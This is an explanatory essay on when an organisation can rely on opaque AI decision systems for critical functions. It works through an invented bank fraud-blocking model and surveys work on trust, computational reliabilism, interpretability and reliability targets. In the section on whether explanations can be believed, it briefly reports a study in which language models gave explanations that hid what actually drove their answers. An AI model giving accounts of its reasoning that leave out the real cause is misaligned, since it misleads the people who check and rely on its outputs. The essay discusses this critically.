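# Trust in black-box autonomous decision systems: when an organisation can rely on them for critical functions

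## What it means to rely on a black-box system

A black-box autonomous decision system makes decisions without a person approving each one, and its users can see its inputs and outputs but not how it gets from one to the other. Most such systems are learned, which means that engineers adjust a model to past cases until its outputs fit them, instead of writing out the rules. Hospitals, banks, transport operators and public offices use learned systems, sometimes for critical functions, meaning tasks whose failure causes serious harm that is hard to reverse. Before handing over such a task, an organisation has to decide whether it may act on the system's outputs without checking them first. It can't follow the system's reasoning to decide this, and it would gain little from the system if it had to check every output.

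In this invented example, a bank lets a model block payments without human approval. The bank handles 200,000 payments a day, of which 200, or one in a thousand, are fraudulent. The model gives each payment a probability of fraud and blocks those that score above a set level. Staff can check 1,000 payments a day: 500 drawn at random and 500 that were flagged. A missed fraud can empty a customer's account, and a wrong block can hold up someone's wages or the deposit on a house. Checking every payment by hand would take 200 times the present staff. The 500 random payments contain, on average, one fraud every two days.

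### Where opacity comes from

A system is opaque to people who cannot know or survey the steps that led to its output. One possible cause is secrecy. The supplier of the bank's model may treat its design as a trade secret, in which case somebody knows how it works and the bank could negotiate for access. Opacity can also result from a lack of skill. If the bank has the code and documentation but employs nobody who can read them, it can hire someone who can.

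Complexity is harder to remove. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025), a survey of the philosophical debate, gives the example of a deep neural network, a model that passes numbers through many layers of simple calculating units. According to the survey, no person or group could halt such a network at a given moment and know its full state, and working out its previous or next state is exceptionally hard. Philosophers call this epistemic opacity. The engineers who built the network are in much the same position as the bank that bought it. The survey also lists semantic opacity, meaning that even someone who had all the numbers might not be able to connect them with anything in the world, such as a stolen card or a customer on holiday.

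Money and contracts can make the system less opaque to the bank, but probably not fully transparent. People disagree about whether the remaining opacity should disqualify a system. Defenders of computational reliabilism, for instance, hold that a system's reliability can justify belief in its outputs even if no one has examined its internal workings.

### Outputs that are probabilities, from systems that change

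People have long depended on machines they do not understand. Few passengers could explain how a lift is controlled, but it does the same thing each time someone presses the button, and passengers can tell that it has failed if it goes to the wrong floor. Users of a learned system often can neither predict what it will do nor tell when it has failed.

Suppose the bank's model gives a payment a 2 per cent probability of fraud, and the payment turns out to be fraudulent. The model has not necessarily made a mistake, because about two in every hundred such payments should be fraudulent if its probabilities are sound. The bank can learn very little from one outcome, so it has to judge the model over many cases.

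A system may change by the time an organisation has collected the evidence to judge it. Some systems include a random step, so the same input can give different results on different runs. A language model, for example, typically draws each next word from a range of likely ones. Suppliers also replace models with newer versions. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2021) quotes the researcher Robert Hoffman on how this feels with ordinary word-processing software. He is confident that the program will handle simple documents and equally confident that it will crash on long ones, and after every upgrade his trust in many of its functions becomes "tentative and skeptical".

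Even if nobody changes the model, the payments it checks change over time. Customers adopt new ways of paying, and fraudsters, who have every reason to learn what the model blocks, try something else. This is usually called drift, a change over time in the cases a system meets or in how those cases relate to the right answer. A good test result from last year is evidence about last year's model and payments, and the bank has to find out how far it applies to today's.

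### Trust and reliance

Research on automation distinguishes trust from reliance, and much of its vocabulary goes back to a review by Lee and See (2004), *Trust in Automation*. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is a behaviour. For a bank that uses a model, it means acting on the model's output without checking it first. Lee and See connect the two through a sequence from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow.

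Circumstances often prevent operators from acting on their trust or distrust of a system. Workload, available time and confidence in their own skill also affect what they do. An analyst at the bank may distrust the model but let its blocks stand because three hundred other cases are waiting, while a colleague may trust it completely but still check each block because the rules require it. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes evidence of this gap from a 1994 study by Bauhs and Cooke, in which information about an expert system helped users match their confidence to its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

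According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers consider trust a kind of reliance, but not mere reliance. Annette Baier distinguished the two by the reaction to failure. Someone who merely relied on another person is disappointed when let down, whereas someone who trusted can be betrayed. Philosophers disagree about what must be added to reliance to make it trust. Some say goodwill, so that trusting a friend with a secret involves expecting her to keep it because she cares. Katherine Hawley says commitment, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* contrasts her position with the goodwill views. In her example, a colleague reliably brings too much lunch to work. Someone could come to count on the leftovers, but this is reliance without trust because the colleague never undertook to provide them.

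On either view, a fraud model looks like a poor candidate for trust, since it has no goodwill and cannot commit itself to anything. Mark Ryan, one of the sceptics whom Durán and Pozzi discuss, concludes that people should say "reliable AI" instead of "trustworthy AI" or drop the phrase. On a less demanding account, trusting someone just means calculating that they will probably do what is expected. A machine can meet that standard, but Ryan and others reply that trust is then no different from reliance. Joanna Bryson also objects on moral grounds that talk of trusting machines helps the people who make and own them to shift the blame when something goes wrong.

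The defenders give different answers. Georg Starke and colleagues attribute minimal agency to AI systems. They compare the systems to a kind of Berlin door key that can't be taken out of the lock until the door is locked, and so helps keep the house shut. The analogy is weak because a key that makes people lock the door is still not answerable for a burglary. Durán and Pozzi similarly doubt whether minimal agency can support responsibility.

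Philip Nickel proposes that a doctor who hands a question to a system expects it to work as it should, and that its designers are obliged to make it do so. Margit Sutrop goes further, arguing that trust in AI is really trust in the people and institutions that develop, deploy and use it. Durán and Pozzi object that developers cannot always foresee what an adaptive system will do.

It makes little difference to the bank who is right, because all the defenders in the survey still require the system to be reliable, and the sceptics accept relying on a reliable machine. Bryson's point still applies, though. If the model blocks a customer's wages, she has a complaint against the bank, which made her a commitment, and not against the model.

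### Trust with the right cause

Jacovi and colleagues give the most exact account of when such an attitude is well founded. They write about individual users and prefer the word "trust" because people tend to attribute intentions to AI, but their conditions apply equally to an organisation's reliance.

In their account, trust requires vulnerability, meaning that it arises only where the person sees a bad outcome as both undesirable and possible. A loan officer who acts on a computed credit score is vulnerable in this way, knowing that the applicant may default. Assessing whether a system deserves trust doesn't require this exposure. The bank could learn about its model before relying on it by running it for some months with no power to block anything and comparing its scores with what happened.

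The next part of their account is the contract, an explicit or implicit statement of what the system is trusted to do. They show why it matters with a model that answers a yes-or-no question correctly half the time, no better than a coin toss. The model is useless if its errors are random, but if an explanation shows that it does better on some kinds of case than on others, a user can anticipate when it is likely to be right, even though its overall accuracy is the same. "Accuracy" would be a bad contract for the bank too, because a model that blocked nothing would be correct on 99.9 per cent of payments and stop no fraud. The bank has to specify how many frauds the model may miss and how many honest payments it may block, and for which kinds of payment, since a model can meet a contract in one context and fail to meet it in another.

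"Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence" defines a model as trustworthy to a contract if it is capable of maintaining that contract. A person trusts the model to the contract if they perceive it as trustworthy in this way and accept vulnerability to its actions. The trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it. To test this, one measures the person's trust, changes the model's real capability (for example, by handicapping it), and measures trust again. If trust does not change, something other than the model's trustworthiness was causing it. In the paper's example, well-funded projects may have both polished interfaces and good models, but a user who trusted the model because of its interface would go on trusting it after it got worse. Such trust is unwarranted even if the model is excellent.

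The supplier's next update could make the bank's model miss twice as many frauds. If the bank relies on the model because of regular checks that can detect the difference, it will come to rely on it less, perhaps slowly, whereas reliance based on the supplier's reputation won't change until the losses mount.

Jacovi and colleagues describe two ways a model's capability can produce trust. A user may understand the model's reasoning and find that it matches good reasoning on the task, or may observe how the model behaves. Opacity rules out much of the first. Trust based on behaviour is, they write, "in essence, trust in the evaluation scheme", and so depends on whether the test cases resemble future ones. Their definition requires the right causal link between capability and trust but does not specify how much capability is enough, which the bank also needs to know. An organisation's reliance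 is warranted only if it has evidence that the system is reliable enough for the particular task, conditions and stakes.

### Matching trust to capability

Lee and See use the term misuse for relying on automation inappropriately and disuse for rejecting what it can do. In one case of misuse, pilots left the autopilot in control as it crashed their Airbus A320. In another, the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, and the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Disuse occurred in paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them.

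"Trust in Automation: Designing for Appropriate Reliance" plots a person's trust in automation against the automation's capability. Trust is calibrated on the diagonal. Points above it represent overtrust, which leads to misuse, and points below it represent distrust, which leads to disuse. Trust should also have good resolution, so that a large change in capability produces a large change in trust, and specificity, so that it attaches to particular functions. An analyst who thinks a fraud model is "pretty good" at everything may be about right on average and still badly misjudge its performance on transfers abroad.

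Trust can be calibrated, matching how reliable the system is, without being warranted, or caused by that reliability. A user who trusts an excellent model because of its interface may, by luck, trust it exactly as much as it deserves, but that trust will be wrong as soon as the model changes. For a system that is going to change, the cause of the trust therefore matters more than whether the trust is calibrated today. Researchers have not settled on one vocabulary for these distinctions, and Mehrotra and colleagues found no agreed definition of appropriate trust in the literature up to mid-2022.

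### The question for an organisation

Whether the bank can rely on its model is too vague a question to answer until the bank specifies which outputs it means and what it will use them for. It might act on a fraud probability of 99 per cent but send one of 60 per cent to a member of staff. The same score might justify blocking a single payment but not closing the customer's account. The bank also needs evidence that would have been different if the model had been worse, and a fallback in case later evidence is unfavourable. Staff who can check 1,000 payments cannot take over 200,000, so the fallback must be something else, such as an older set of written rules or a delay on large transfers, and the bank must know beforehand how much fraud it would let through.

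## Does opacity rule a system out?

One objection to black-box systems is that nobody is justified in acting on an output unless someone can follow the steps that led to it. If that is right, these systems are unfit for critical functions however well they perform, and even years of testing would not justify the bank in relying on its model.

### The argument from opacity

Philosophers worked out the argument for computer simulations before they applied it to learned systems. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, describe two ways in which a computation can be epistemically opaque to a person. She may have no access to the steps, for instance because the computer discards them faster than anyone could record them. Or she may have a complete record but be unable to survey it, meaning she can't check every step in the time she has. If the bank's model carries out ten million multiplications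 for each payment and an analyst can check one multiplication per second, checking a single payment would take her almost four months without a break.

The sceptic argues that a result is justified by the chain of steps leading to it, as a theorem is justified by its proof. On this view, no one is justified in believing the result of a large computation, because no one can check the whole chain, and anyone who acts on the result is gambling with other people's money or health. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) agree that a doctor needs reliable knowledge that a treatment is likely to help before she is morally justified in giving it, but they argue that this knowledge could also come from sources other than the steps of the computation.

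Julian Newman objects that opacity is a symptom of bad software engineering, and that a well-designed program, built in separate modules, is not opaque. Durán and Formanek reply that good engineering depends on hiding detail, since a programmer who uses someone else's module does not look inside it. Newman's objection is even weaker for learned systems, because engineers who write tidy modules still do not choose the millions of numbers that training puts in them.

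The premise about proof is weak. If knowledge required a chain of steps that someone had checked, hardly anyone would know anything by looking. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (Smart, James and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of seeing that a door is closed. The person who sees it can't describe how her visual system produced the impression, but when she reaches the door it is closed, as it has been nearly every time, and most people would say she knew that it was.

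### Computational reliabilism

The view behind this example is reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that reliably leads to true beliefs, whether or not the believer can explain the process. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) applies this view to algorithms and calls it computational reliabilism. He holds that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if the algorithm is reliable. A reliable algorithm produces true outputs most of the time, where "true" means adequate for the purpose at hand. Durán treats reliability as a propensity, so it depends on what the algorithm would do over a suitable range of cases as well as what it has done so far.

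Nobody can observe a propensity directly, so Durán requires developers to specify, code and maintain the algorithm using what he calls reliability indicators. These are methods, measurements, skills and practices outside the algorithm that give people reason to consider it reliable. He sorts them into three types.

Indicators of technical performance include measured accuracy, comparison with cases with known answers, the record of similar methods elsewhere, and past failures. Durán cites Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine whose software faults led to overdoses. Its makers had not tested the software enough, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup mechanism to stop a software fault from harming a patient.

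Indicators of scientific practice concern how far the algorithm draws on expert knowledge of its subject. Durán's example is BenevolentAI, a system that searches research papers, drug-industry data and known links between genes, diseases and drugs. It picked out baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for COVID-19. He compares it with an imaginary version that picks a drug by analysing data with no medical knowledge built in. He thinks researchers would have no reason to believe the imaginary version's output until they had connected it with what they knew about the disease and run clinical trials.

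The remaining indicators come from social scrutiny, such as debate, replication and criticism by outsiders. After the team announced the baricitinib finding, other researchers warned that the drug could weaken the body's defences against other viruses, which would be especially dangerous for patients with already weak immune systems. The team largely accepted this, and the criticism narrowed the range of patients to whom the finding applied.

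The bank could look for counterparts to all of these. It has test results, fraud investigators who can say whether the model's inputs make sense, and auditors who can challenge the model. But Durán acknowledges in his chapter that he has no settled account of how much weight each indicator should carry or what to do when they conflict. If the test results are excellent but the investigators think the inputs are absurd, a bank following computational reliabilism would take both seriously and then have to use its own judgement.

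### A face classifier with a high score

Durán's main illustration of why accuracy is not enough is a 2016 study in which Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network to sort identity photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal". Of more than 1,850 photographs, about 1,120 showed people without convictions, and the rest showed people who had been convicted or were wanted by the police. The network scored 0.954 on a standard measure, the area under the curve. Strictly, this means that, given one random photograph from each group, the network would give the "criminal" one the higher score about 95 per cent of the time. Durán instead takes it to mean that the network classified about 95 per cent of faces correctly.

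Wu and Zhang also retrained the network with randomly assigned labels to check that it had not memorised the photographs. Its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, about the level of chance. This suggests that, with the real labels, the network had found some difference between the two sets of pictures.

Durán argues that this did not justify believing that a particular person was a criminal. Developers can raise a score through their choice of data and settings. The categories also have no connection with what is known about crime, since who counts as a criminal depends on laws, social conditions and court decisions, while the network used only features such as the distance between the eyes. He also thinks transparency would not have helped, because a list of the facial measurements behind a score explains how the network produced it without giving any reason to believe it. This seems to go too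 far, since someone who learned that the curve of a mouth had decided the output would have had an excellent reason to disbelieve it. Durán concedes in a footnote that a defender of explanations could make a similar argument.

The example also fits poorly with his own definition. If the network identified criminals with few errors among people outside its training data, then its outputs came from a reliable algorithm, and by that definition belief in them would be justified whatever criminologists thought. The case is more convincing if the high score was poor evidence of reliability. Two collections of photographs can differ because of how researchers gathered them or whom the police tend to arrest. Durán doubts that the network would be as accurate on a larger and more varied collection.

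On this reading, expert knowledge and outside criticism matter because they help people predict whether measured accuracy will last. The bank can benefit from both without a theory of fraud. Its customers also report every day which payments they did not make, so it can keep checking the system's accuracy, which a single score on one set of pictures doesn't allow.

### Reliable over which cases?

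"True outputs most of the time" does not specify which outputs to count. Suppose the bank's model catches 160 of the day's 200 frauds and wrongly blocks 200 of the 199,800 honest payments. It is then right about 199,760 of 200,000 payments, or 99.88 per cent, but only 160 of its 360 blocks, or 44 per cent, are correct. A customer whose rent payment is blocked therefore faces a type of decision that the model gets wrong more often than right, despite its high overall accuracy. The share of correct blocks could be lower still among people who have just moved abroad.

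This is the reference-class problem. Any single case belongs to many classes, each with its own success rate, and the facts about the case do not determine which class is the right one. A closely related problem in epistemology is the generality problem, which Earl Conee and Richard Feldman pressed against reliabilism in 1998. Durán asks for good results over an appropriate range of cases, so whether a system meets that standard depends on who decides which range is appropriate.

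Philosophers have not agreed on how to choose the class of past cases, but an organisation can choose one that fits the decision it has to make. If the bank wants to know whether it may block payments automatically, it should use past blocks, and it should count them separately for any group of customers whom errors would hurt more. A narrower class is more relevant to the case in hand but contains fewer past cases, which makes the statistics weaker.

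Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) point out in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that a person and an AI system deciding together may do better overall than either would alone, yet do worse for some subgroup, which the overall figure doesn't show. They add that calculating any such figure requires knowing the right answers, which nobody does at the moment of decision. A track record can therefore support trust in the process that produced a block, but it can't show whether this particular block is among the 160 or the 200.

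Sometimes using the system changes the class. Durán discusses a model for predicting pneumonia risk, described by Caruana and colleagues in 2015, which rated patients with asthma as low-risk. The rating matched the records because hospitals had given these patients extra care for their asthma, which kept their risk down. A hospital that relied on the score to send them home would have taken away the care that made the score accurate. It needed to know how patients fare when doctors act on the score, and the old records contained no such patients.

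### Whether a track record travels

Dragonflies find water by the way it polarises light. This method is reliable where there is no oil, but oil polarises light even more strongly than water does. Smart and colleagues recount that dragonflies therefore land in pools of oil and get stuck.

Duede (2022) argues in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* that past success alone cannot justify reliance on a deep-learning model, and gives two reasons. First, training can produce many models that do equally well on the test data but behave differently in use, a problem engineers call underspecification. One fraud model might rely on the age of the receiving account and another on the type of phone the customer used. The two would look equally good until a phone maker changed its software. Second, in some kinds of data, unusual cases are so numerous and varied that even a large test set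 contains only a fraction of them.

If people could read the models, they could throw out the one that relied on the phone. Opacity makes this impossible, or at least much harder. Duede still thinks scientists can be justified in relying on deep-learning models. He thinks the grounds for doing so differ from those for trusting instruments or colleagues, and that philosophers have yet to work them out.

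His argument is strong when the evidence is a record from a single set of conditions, but weaker when tests deliberately vary those conditions. The bank can run both fraud models on payments from another year, another country or another make of phone, and see where their results differ. But it will find only the differences it thought to test for, and fraudsters will look for others.

Moving a system to a new place raises the same worry. Durán's example is Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. By his account, it did well in the United States, but when hospitals in South Korea and Denmark introduced it, only a fraction of its outputs matched local doctors' judgement. He calls such a system locally reliable. The evidence is less clear than he suggests. A mismatch may reflect different medical customs and does not show which side was wrong, and journalists reported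 that IBM had exaggerated many of its claims. Still, a hospital in Copenhagen could not have known from the American record alone how well the system would work there.

### Who has to be convinced

Pure reliabilism allows a belief to be justified even if nobody knows that the process behind it is reliable. This is of little use to a bank deciding whether to hand over a task, because the bank can't base its decision on reliability that no one has established. In *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, Schmidt and Blatt (2026) therefore read computational reliabilism as a practical theory for responsible people, who must be able to state and defend their reasons for thinking a system reliable.

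They argue that reliability is a property of the whole process by which a person forms a belief, including how she interprets the system's output. Their example is KIARA, a German project developing robots to help the emergency services investigate dangers such as dirty bombs. A display reading "door, 100%" may convince an inexperienced operator that there is certainly a door, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more careful. The same output can therefore be part of a reliable process for one operator but not for another.

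Schmidt and Blatt grant that it may make sense to assess the machine alone when no human takes part in the decision. The bank's automatic blocks are decisions of this kind. But bank staff can misread the fraud scores they see when checking flagged payments, and managers can misread the summaries they get of the model's performance.

In their view, how reliable a system must be depends on what is at stake. They borrow a well-known pair of cases from epistemology. A man remembers that his bank opens on Saturdays and decides to pay in a cheque then instead of queueing on Friday. If a delay would cost him a small fine, most people would say he knows the bank will be open, but if it would ruin him, they feel he ought to check. Philosophers disagree about whether stakes can affect what someone knows. An organisation doesn't have to settle that dispute, because even those who say the man knows in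 both cases can agree that he should check when a delay would ruin him.

Most users and customers can't assess the indicators themselves. The KIARA robot contains software from communities with an unknown number of developers, possibly hundreds, and a police officer can't judge their work. Schmidt and Blatt conclude that she has to rely on certifiers, independent institutions that test systems against recognised standards. To test a system properly, certifiers need a document that Schmidt and Blatt call a construction model. It describes the main components, how they interact, the important design choices, the problems the developers foresee and what they have done about them.

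Requiring a construction model brings back some of the transparency that reliabilism was supposed to make unnecessary. The requirement is more modest than the sceptic's, because a construction model describes how people built the system, not how it reached any one output. The bank can reasonably refuse a supplier who won't show this document to an independent assessor.

### Comparison with human experts

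Defenders of black-box systems often reply that human experts are black boxes too. Smart and colleagues retell an example of Feldman's in which an expert bird-watcher and a novice both correctly identify a pink-spotted flycatcher. The novice is guessing and the expert is not, but if asked how she knew, the expert may be able to say little more than that she knows birds. Durán and Jongsma add that doctors take responsibility for using MRI scanners whose inner workings they could not fully explain, and that patients accept explanations doctors give after the event.

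The comparison shows that it would be inconsistent to demand a complete account of every step from a machine and none from a doctor, but not that people have equally good evidence about both. Duede denies that the justification for trusting experts carries over to models, because people stand in a different relation to an expert's reasoning than to the process inside a model. Ordinary life offers examples. The bird-watcher can say that the light was poor, or that the bird might have been a similar species. Other people have learned in the same ways she did, so they have a fair idea of the mistakes people still make after such training. She can also lose her reputation. A network trained on millions of bird pictures may make fewer mistakes than she does and still fail on a picture that no person would find difficult.

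Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, proposes comparing opaque systems with working dogs instead. A handler can't follow a dog's reasoning either, but he works closely with it and answers for what it does. Wood admits the comparison is imperfect, but it rightly places responsibility on the person using the system. It suits the bank less well because the bank's system makes 200,000 decisions a day, far more than a handler has to watch, and an update can change it overnight.

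### Interpretable models and the price of accuracy

An organisation may not need an opaque system at all. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues for interpretable models, which people can read, such as a short list of rules or a points table. She denies that such models must be less accurate, and reports that simple models often do about as well as complicated ones when the data come in meaningful columns, such as ages, dates and amounts. For example, a list of three rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend.

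COMPAS is opaque at least partly because its supplier keeps it secret, so the example mainly shows that the courts gained nothing from the secrecy. It is weaker evidence about neural networks that read X-rays, because their input is thousands of pixels, none of which means anything on its own.

In the same year, the philosopher Alex John London defended accurate but opaque systems in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still do not fully understand why lithium steadies people's moods. Careful trials justified the use of these drugs. Doctors have also adopted treatments that had persuasive theories behind them but did not work. London argues that because medical knowledge of causes is so patchy, hospitals should care more about proof that a system is accurate than about an explanation of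 how it works.

London's comparison with aspirin holds best for a system that, like aspirin, stays the same. A supplier can change a model between one trial and the next. But London is right that a plausible explanation of how something works is no substitute for testing, and this applies equally to Rudin's readable models.

Durán and Jongsma object to Rudin that interpretable systems might defeat the purpose of using AI. This objection holds only if such systems perform worse, which Rudin disputes. The bank can test this for its own task by fitting an interpretable model and a black-box model to the same past payments and comparing them on later ones. If the black box catches 160 frauds a day and the interpretable model 158, and both wrongly block the same number of payments, choosing the black box would mean giving up a readable model to catch two more frauds a day. If the interpretable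 model catches only 100, choosing it would mean 60 more customers lose money each day so that staff can read the rules. The bank cannot tell from Rudin's general finding or London's which of these results it will get.

People can also find errors in a readable model that accuracy figures don't show. A doctor who saw that asthma lowered a model's predicted risk from pneumonia would know at once that something was wrong, even if the model had passed every test on past records.

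### Whether explanations can be believed

Many organisations keep the black box and add a tool that explains its outputs afterwards. One widely used tool, LIME, fits a simple model to the black box's behaviour on inputs similar to the case being explained. If a system predicts that a patient has flu, LIME might list sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

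Durán and Jongsma think that using a tool such as LIME to explain a black box only moves the problem, because the user now has to believe that the tool, which is also an opaque algorithm, describes the black box correctly. This argument doesn't rule out all such tools, because a reliabilist should accept that users can test an explanation without knowing how the tool works. If LIME lists sneezing as a reason for a prediction of flu, they can remove sneezing from the record and see whether the prediction becomes weaker. Later in the same article, Durán and Jongsma themselves count transparency among the things that contribute to reliability.

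Rudin's objection is harder to answer. An explanation that matched the black box in every case would itself be a complete model of it, and the organisation could use it instead. Any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. If the bank's tool gave a false reason for one block in ten, it would mislead 36 of the 360 customers blocked each day about why their payments were stopped. Neither the customers nor the staff could tell which reasons were false.

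Language models can explain their answers in fluent prose, but Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, warn that these explanations may not reflect what drove the answer. In one study they cite, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models sample questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions, even where it was wrong, and their step-by-step explanations did not mention the pattern. The models in that study are old now, but it shows that a plausible explanation can leave out the real cause.

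After-the-fact explanations are most useful to people looking for faults across many cases. If fraud investigators find the make of a phone near the top of hundreds of explanations, they have a lead to test by experiment, even if some of the explanations are wrong. The explanations are less useful to a customer who cares about only one decision, because they are weak evidence about any single case.

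### What the bank owes to a customer

Smart and colleagues accept reliabilism about belief. They say people can be justified in believing a reliable model's outputs without an explanation, and complaints that nobody understands the model are probably misplaced. They disagree with reliabilists about decisions that seriously affect someone's life, such as a prison term or a loan. These decisions also need moral justification, they argue, which requires that the person affected be able to contest the decision and hold someone accountable for it.

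They use COMPAS to show why accuracy doesn't provide this. A risk score may correctly predict the rate of new arrests in a group of 10,000 prisoners, but it gives no reason why a particular prisoner is likely to reoffend, and he can't add information about circumstances that would count in his favour. He could accept every published figure about the score's accuracy and still have a complaint.

In practice, it is hard to contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it, although Smart and colleagues do not rest their case on a duty to give reasons as such, which people often say is owed to anyone harmed by a decision. A customer whose wages the bank has blocked needs to know what counted against her before she can show that the block was a mistake. If the bank tells her only that a reliable system made the decision, she has to guess what to disprove.

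Their remedy is to surround the model with a moral "wrapper" of human procedures that let people challenge its outputs and make someone answerable for them. This weakens their stronger claim that opaque models are incompatible with moral justification, because the wrapper can work while the model stays opaque. When the blocked customer complains, a member of staff can review the payment afresh, ask her for a payslip and release the money. The bank then gives her a reason based on the facts of her case, without anyone having to work out what the model did. If all 360 blocked customers asked for this on the same day, the bank could just about manage it, but would have to give up most of its 500 checks on flagged payments.

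The wrapper fails if the reviewer defers to the score or if the harm can't be undone. A bank can release wages a few hours late and apologise, but a successful appeal does not give a prisoner back the months he has served, and a customer who has lost a house because the deposit arrived late gets little from a review the following week. People need the chance to object to such decisions before they take effect. Durán and Jongsma defend black-box systems in medicine but reach a similar conclusion, that a reliable output does not by itself justify treatment. If a system predicts that a premature baby will develop an infection, one doctor may give antibiotics at once and another may wait for symptoms because of the side effects. Both care about safety, and greater accuracy will not settle which of them is right.

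### Outputs with no right answer to check

Computational reliabilism depends on counting true outputs, but many organisations now ask language models questions that have no true answer. Suppose the bank also asks one whether to close the account of a customer with three disputed payments or keep it open under watch. The bank will never learn what would have happened had it made the other choice, so it can't measure an error rate.

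Vardi and Sedoc propose judging such a recommendation by how widely it holds up when the question changes, using four grades. A recommendation has no warrant if it lacks support for the question as asked. It has conditional warrant if it has that support but loses it when someone fills in reasonable details. It has basic warrant if it is still supported with those details but not in related situations, and strong warrant if it is supported in both cases.

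They estimate the grade by repeating the question, rephrasing it or swapping the order of the options, then making it more specific, and finally broadening or shifting it. Any reversal counts as a failure at that stage. If the model recommends closing the account when "close" is listed first but keeping it open when "close" is listed second, the recommendation has no warrant. If the recommendation changes only when the customer is a student, the warrant is conditional, and the bank has learned something about when not to follow it.

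They tested the method on 40 questions whose grades experts had set or confirmed in advance. For all six models tested, the average grade never fell as the expected grade rose, and the upward trend was statistically significant in five. On another 100 questions, people answering independently tended to agree more with each other on recommendations that had higher grades. This held for all seven models tested and was statistically significant in six.

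These results suggest that the tests measure something real about how robust a recommendation is. They do not show that robust recommendations are right, nor do Vardi and Sedoc claim this. A model that was consistently biased against customers from one district would pass every stage, and if the people in the comparison shared the bias, they would agree with its recommendations. The bank learns more from a failure than from a pass, because nobody should act on advice that changes when the options are reordered, while advice that stays the same may still be bad.

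*Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) focuses instead on what a system must offer its user. It presupposes accuracy and adds three necessary conditions. The system must make the limits of its competence clear when they matter, and continue to do so when the user pushes back. It must let the user inspect and contest the basis of a claim. A citation alone is not enough for this, because the user must be able to see whether the source supports that particular claim. Finally, the system must not marginalise the knowledge and experience of the people who use it or whom it affects.

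A user can do much of this without examining any of the computation. If the model's output includes a rule about closing accounts and a link to the paragraph that contains it, she can read the paragraph. But then she is checking the output before acting on it, which is not the kind of reliance that matters to the bank. Such checks are practical for a few hard cases a day, but not for 200,000 payments. The framework is also only a statement of principle so far, because Karnatak and colleagues do not offer a way to measure whether a system meets it.

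### When opacity does disqualify a system

Opacity alone does not rule a system out, because people can have good grounds for believing an output without following how it was derived. If an organisation has no such grounds, however, opacity does rule the system out.

Opacity most clearly rules out relying on a system when nobody can check its outputs against anything. This would have been true of Wu and Zhang's classifier if a police force had used it on people who had not yet committed a crime, and it is true of a language model that advises on one-off decisions. Staff may still read such advice for ideas, but an organisation that acts on it unchecked has neither the system's reasoning nor a track record to justify doing so.

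A system's track record may also cover the wrong conditions. A system for handling rare emergencies will meet few of them, each unlike the last, and its performance on ordinary days is weak evidence of what it will do in one. The first sign of a fault may be a serious error, so the organisation needs protection in advance, either from a readable model or from a separate safeguard that limits what the system can do. Without either, a critical function of this kind should stay with people or simpler machinery.

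Opacity is hard to defend, however reliable the system is, when it exposes the organisation to risk without bringing any benefit. This applies when a supplier hides a design from independent assessors, or when a black-box model does no better than a list of rules.

For some decisions, such as a prison sentence, the affected person deserves to hear the actual grounds before the decision takes effect, from someone whose mind they could change. The law may require reasons in other cases too, however accurate the system is. In such cases, an opaque score can at most prompt a person to investigate, and whoever decides must have grounds that would hold up without the score.

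The bank's plan to block payments falls under none of these so far. Customers report which payments were fraudulent, a wrong block can usually be reversed within hours, and the bank can test whether a simpler model would work as well. House deposits are an exception because a late one can do lasting damage, so the bank would need a faster way to get a human decision on them. If it wanted to use the same model to close accounts, it would need staff who could say what the customer had done.

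## Setting a reliability target and testing against it

The bank can't check the model's reasoning, so its case for relying on the model has to rest mainly on results. Before collecting any, it has to write down which mistakes it wants to prevent and how many of them it could tolerate. Those choices determine how long the testing will take, and some targets would take too long to test.

### Naming the serious failure

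A serious failure is a wrong decision of a kind the organisation has said in advance it must almost never make. The bank could define it as letting through a fraudulent payment that takes more than half the money in a customer's account. Two members of staff would nearly always agree on whether a case fits that definition. "Missed fraud" would be too broad, because a stolen train fare would count the same as someone's stolen savings. The bank should settle the wording before testing starts, because afterwards anyone who wants the model to pass has a reason to argue that a particular case doesn't count.

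The tolerable failure rate depends on the harm a failure causes and on what the organisation does now. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, describe how engineers derive a computer's target from the safety of the larger system it belongs to. They also say that a moderately dependable machine can reduce risk if it replaces people who often fail, as a surgical robot might. Suppose the bank decides that it could investigate and repay two emptied accounts a day. If it handles 200,000 payments a day, its target is 1 serious failure in 100,000 decisions. About 730 customers a year would still have their accounts emptied, and the bank would have to compare this with the number who lose money this way under its present rules.

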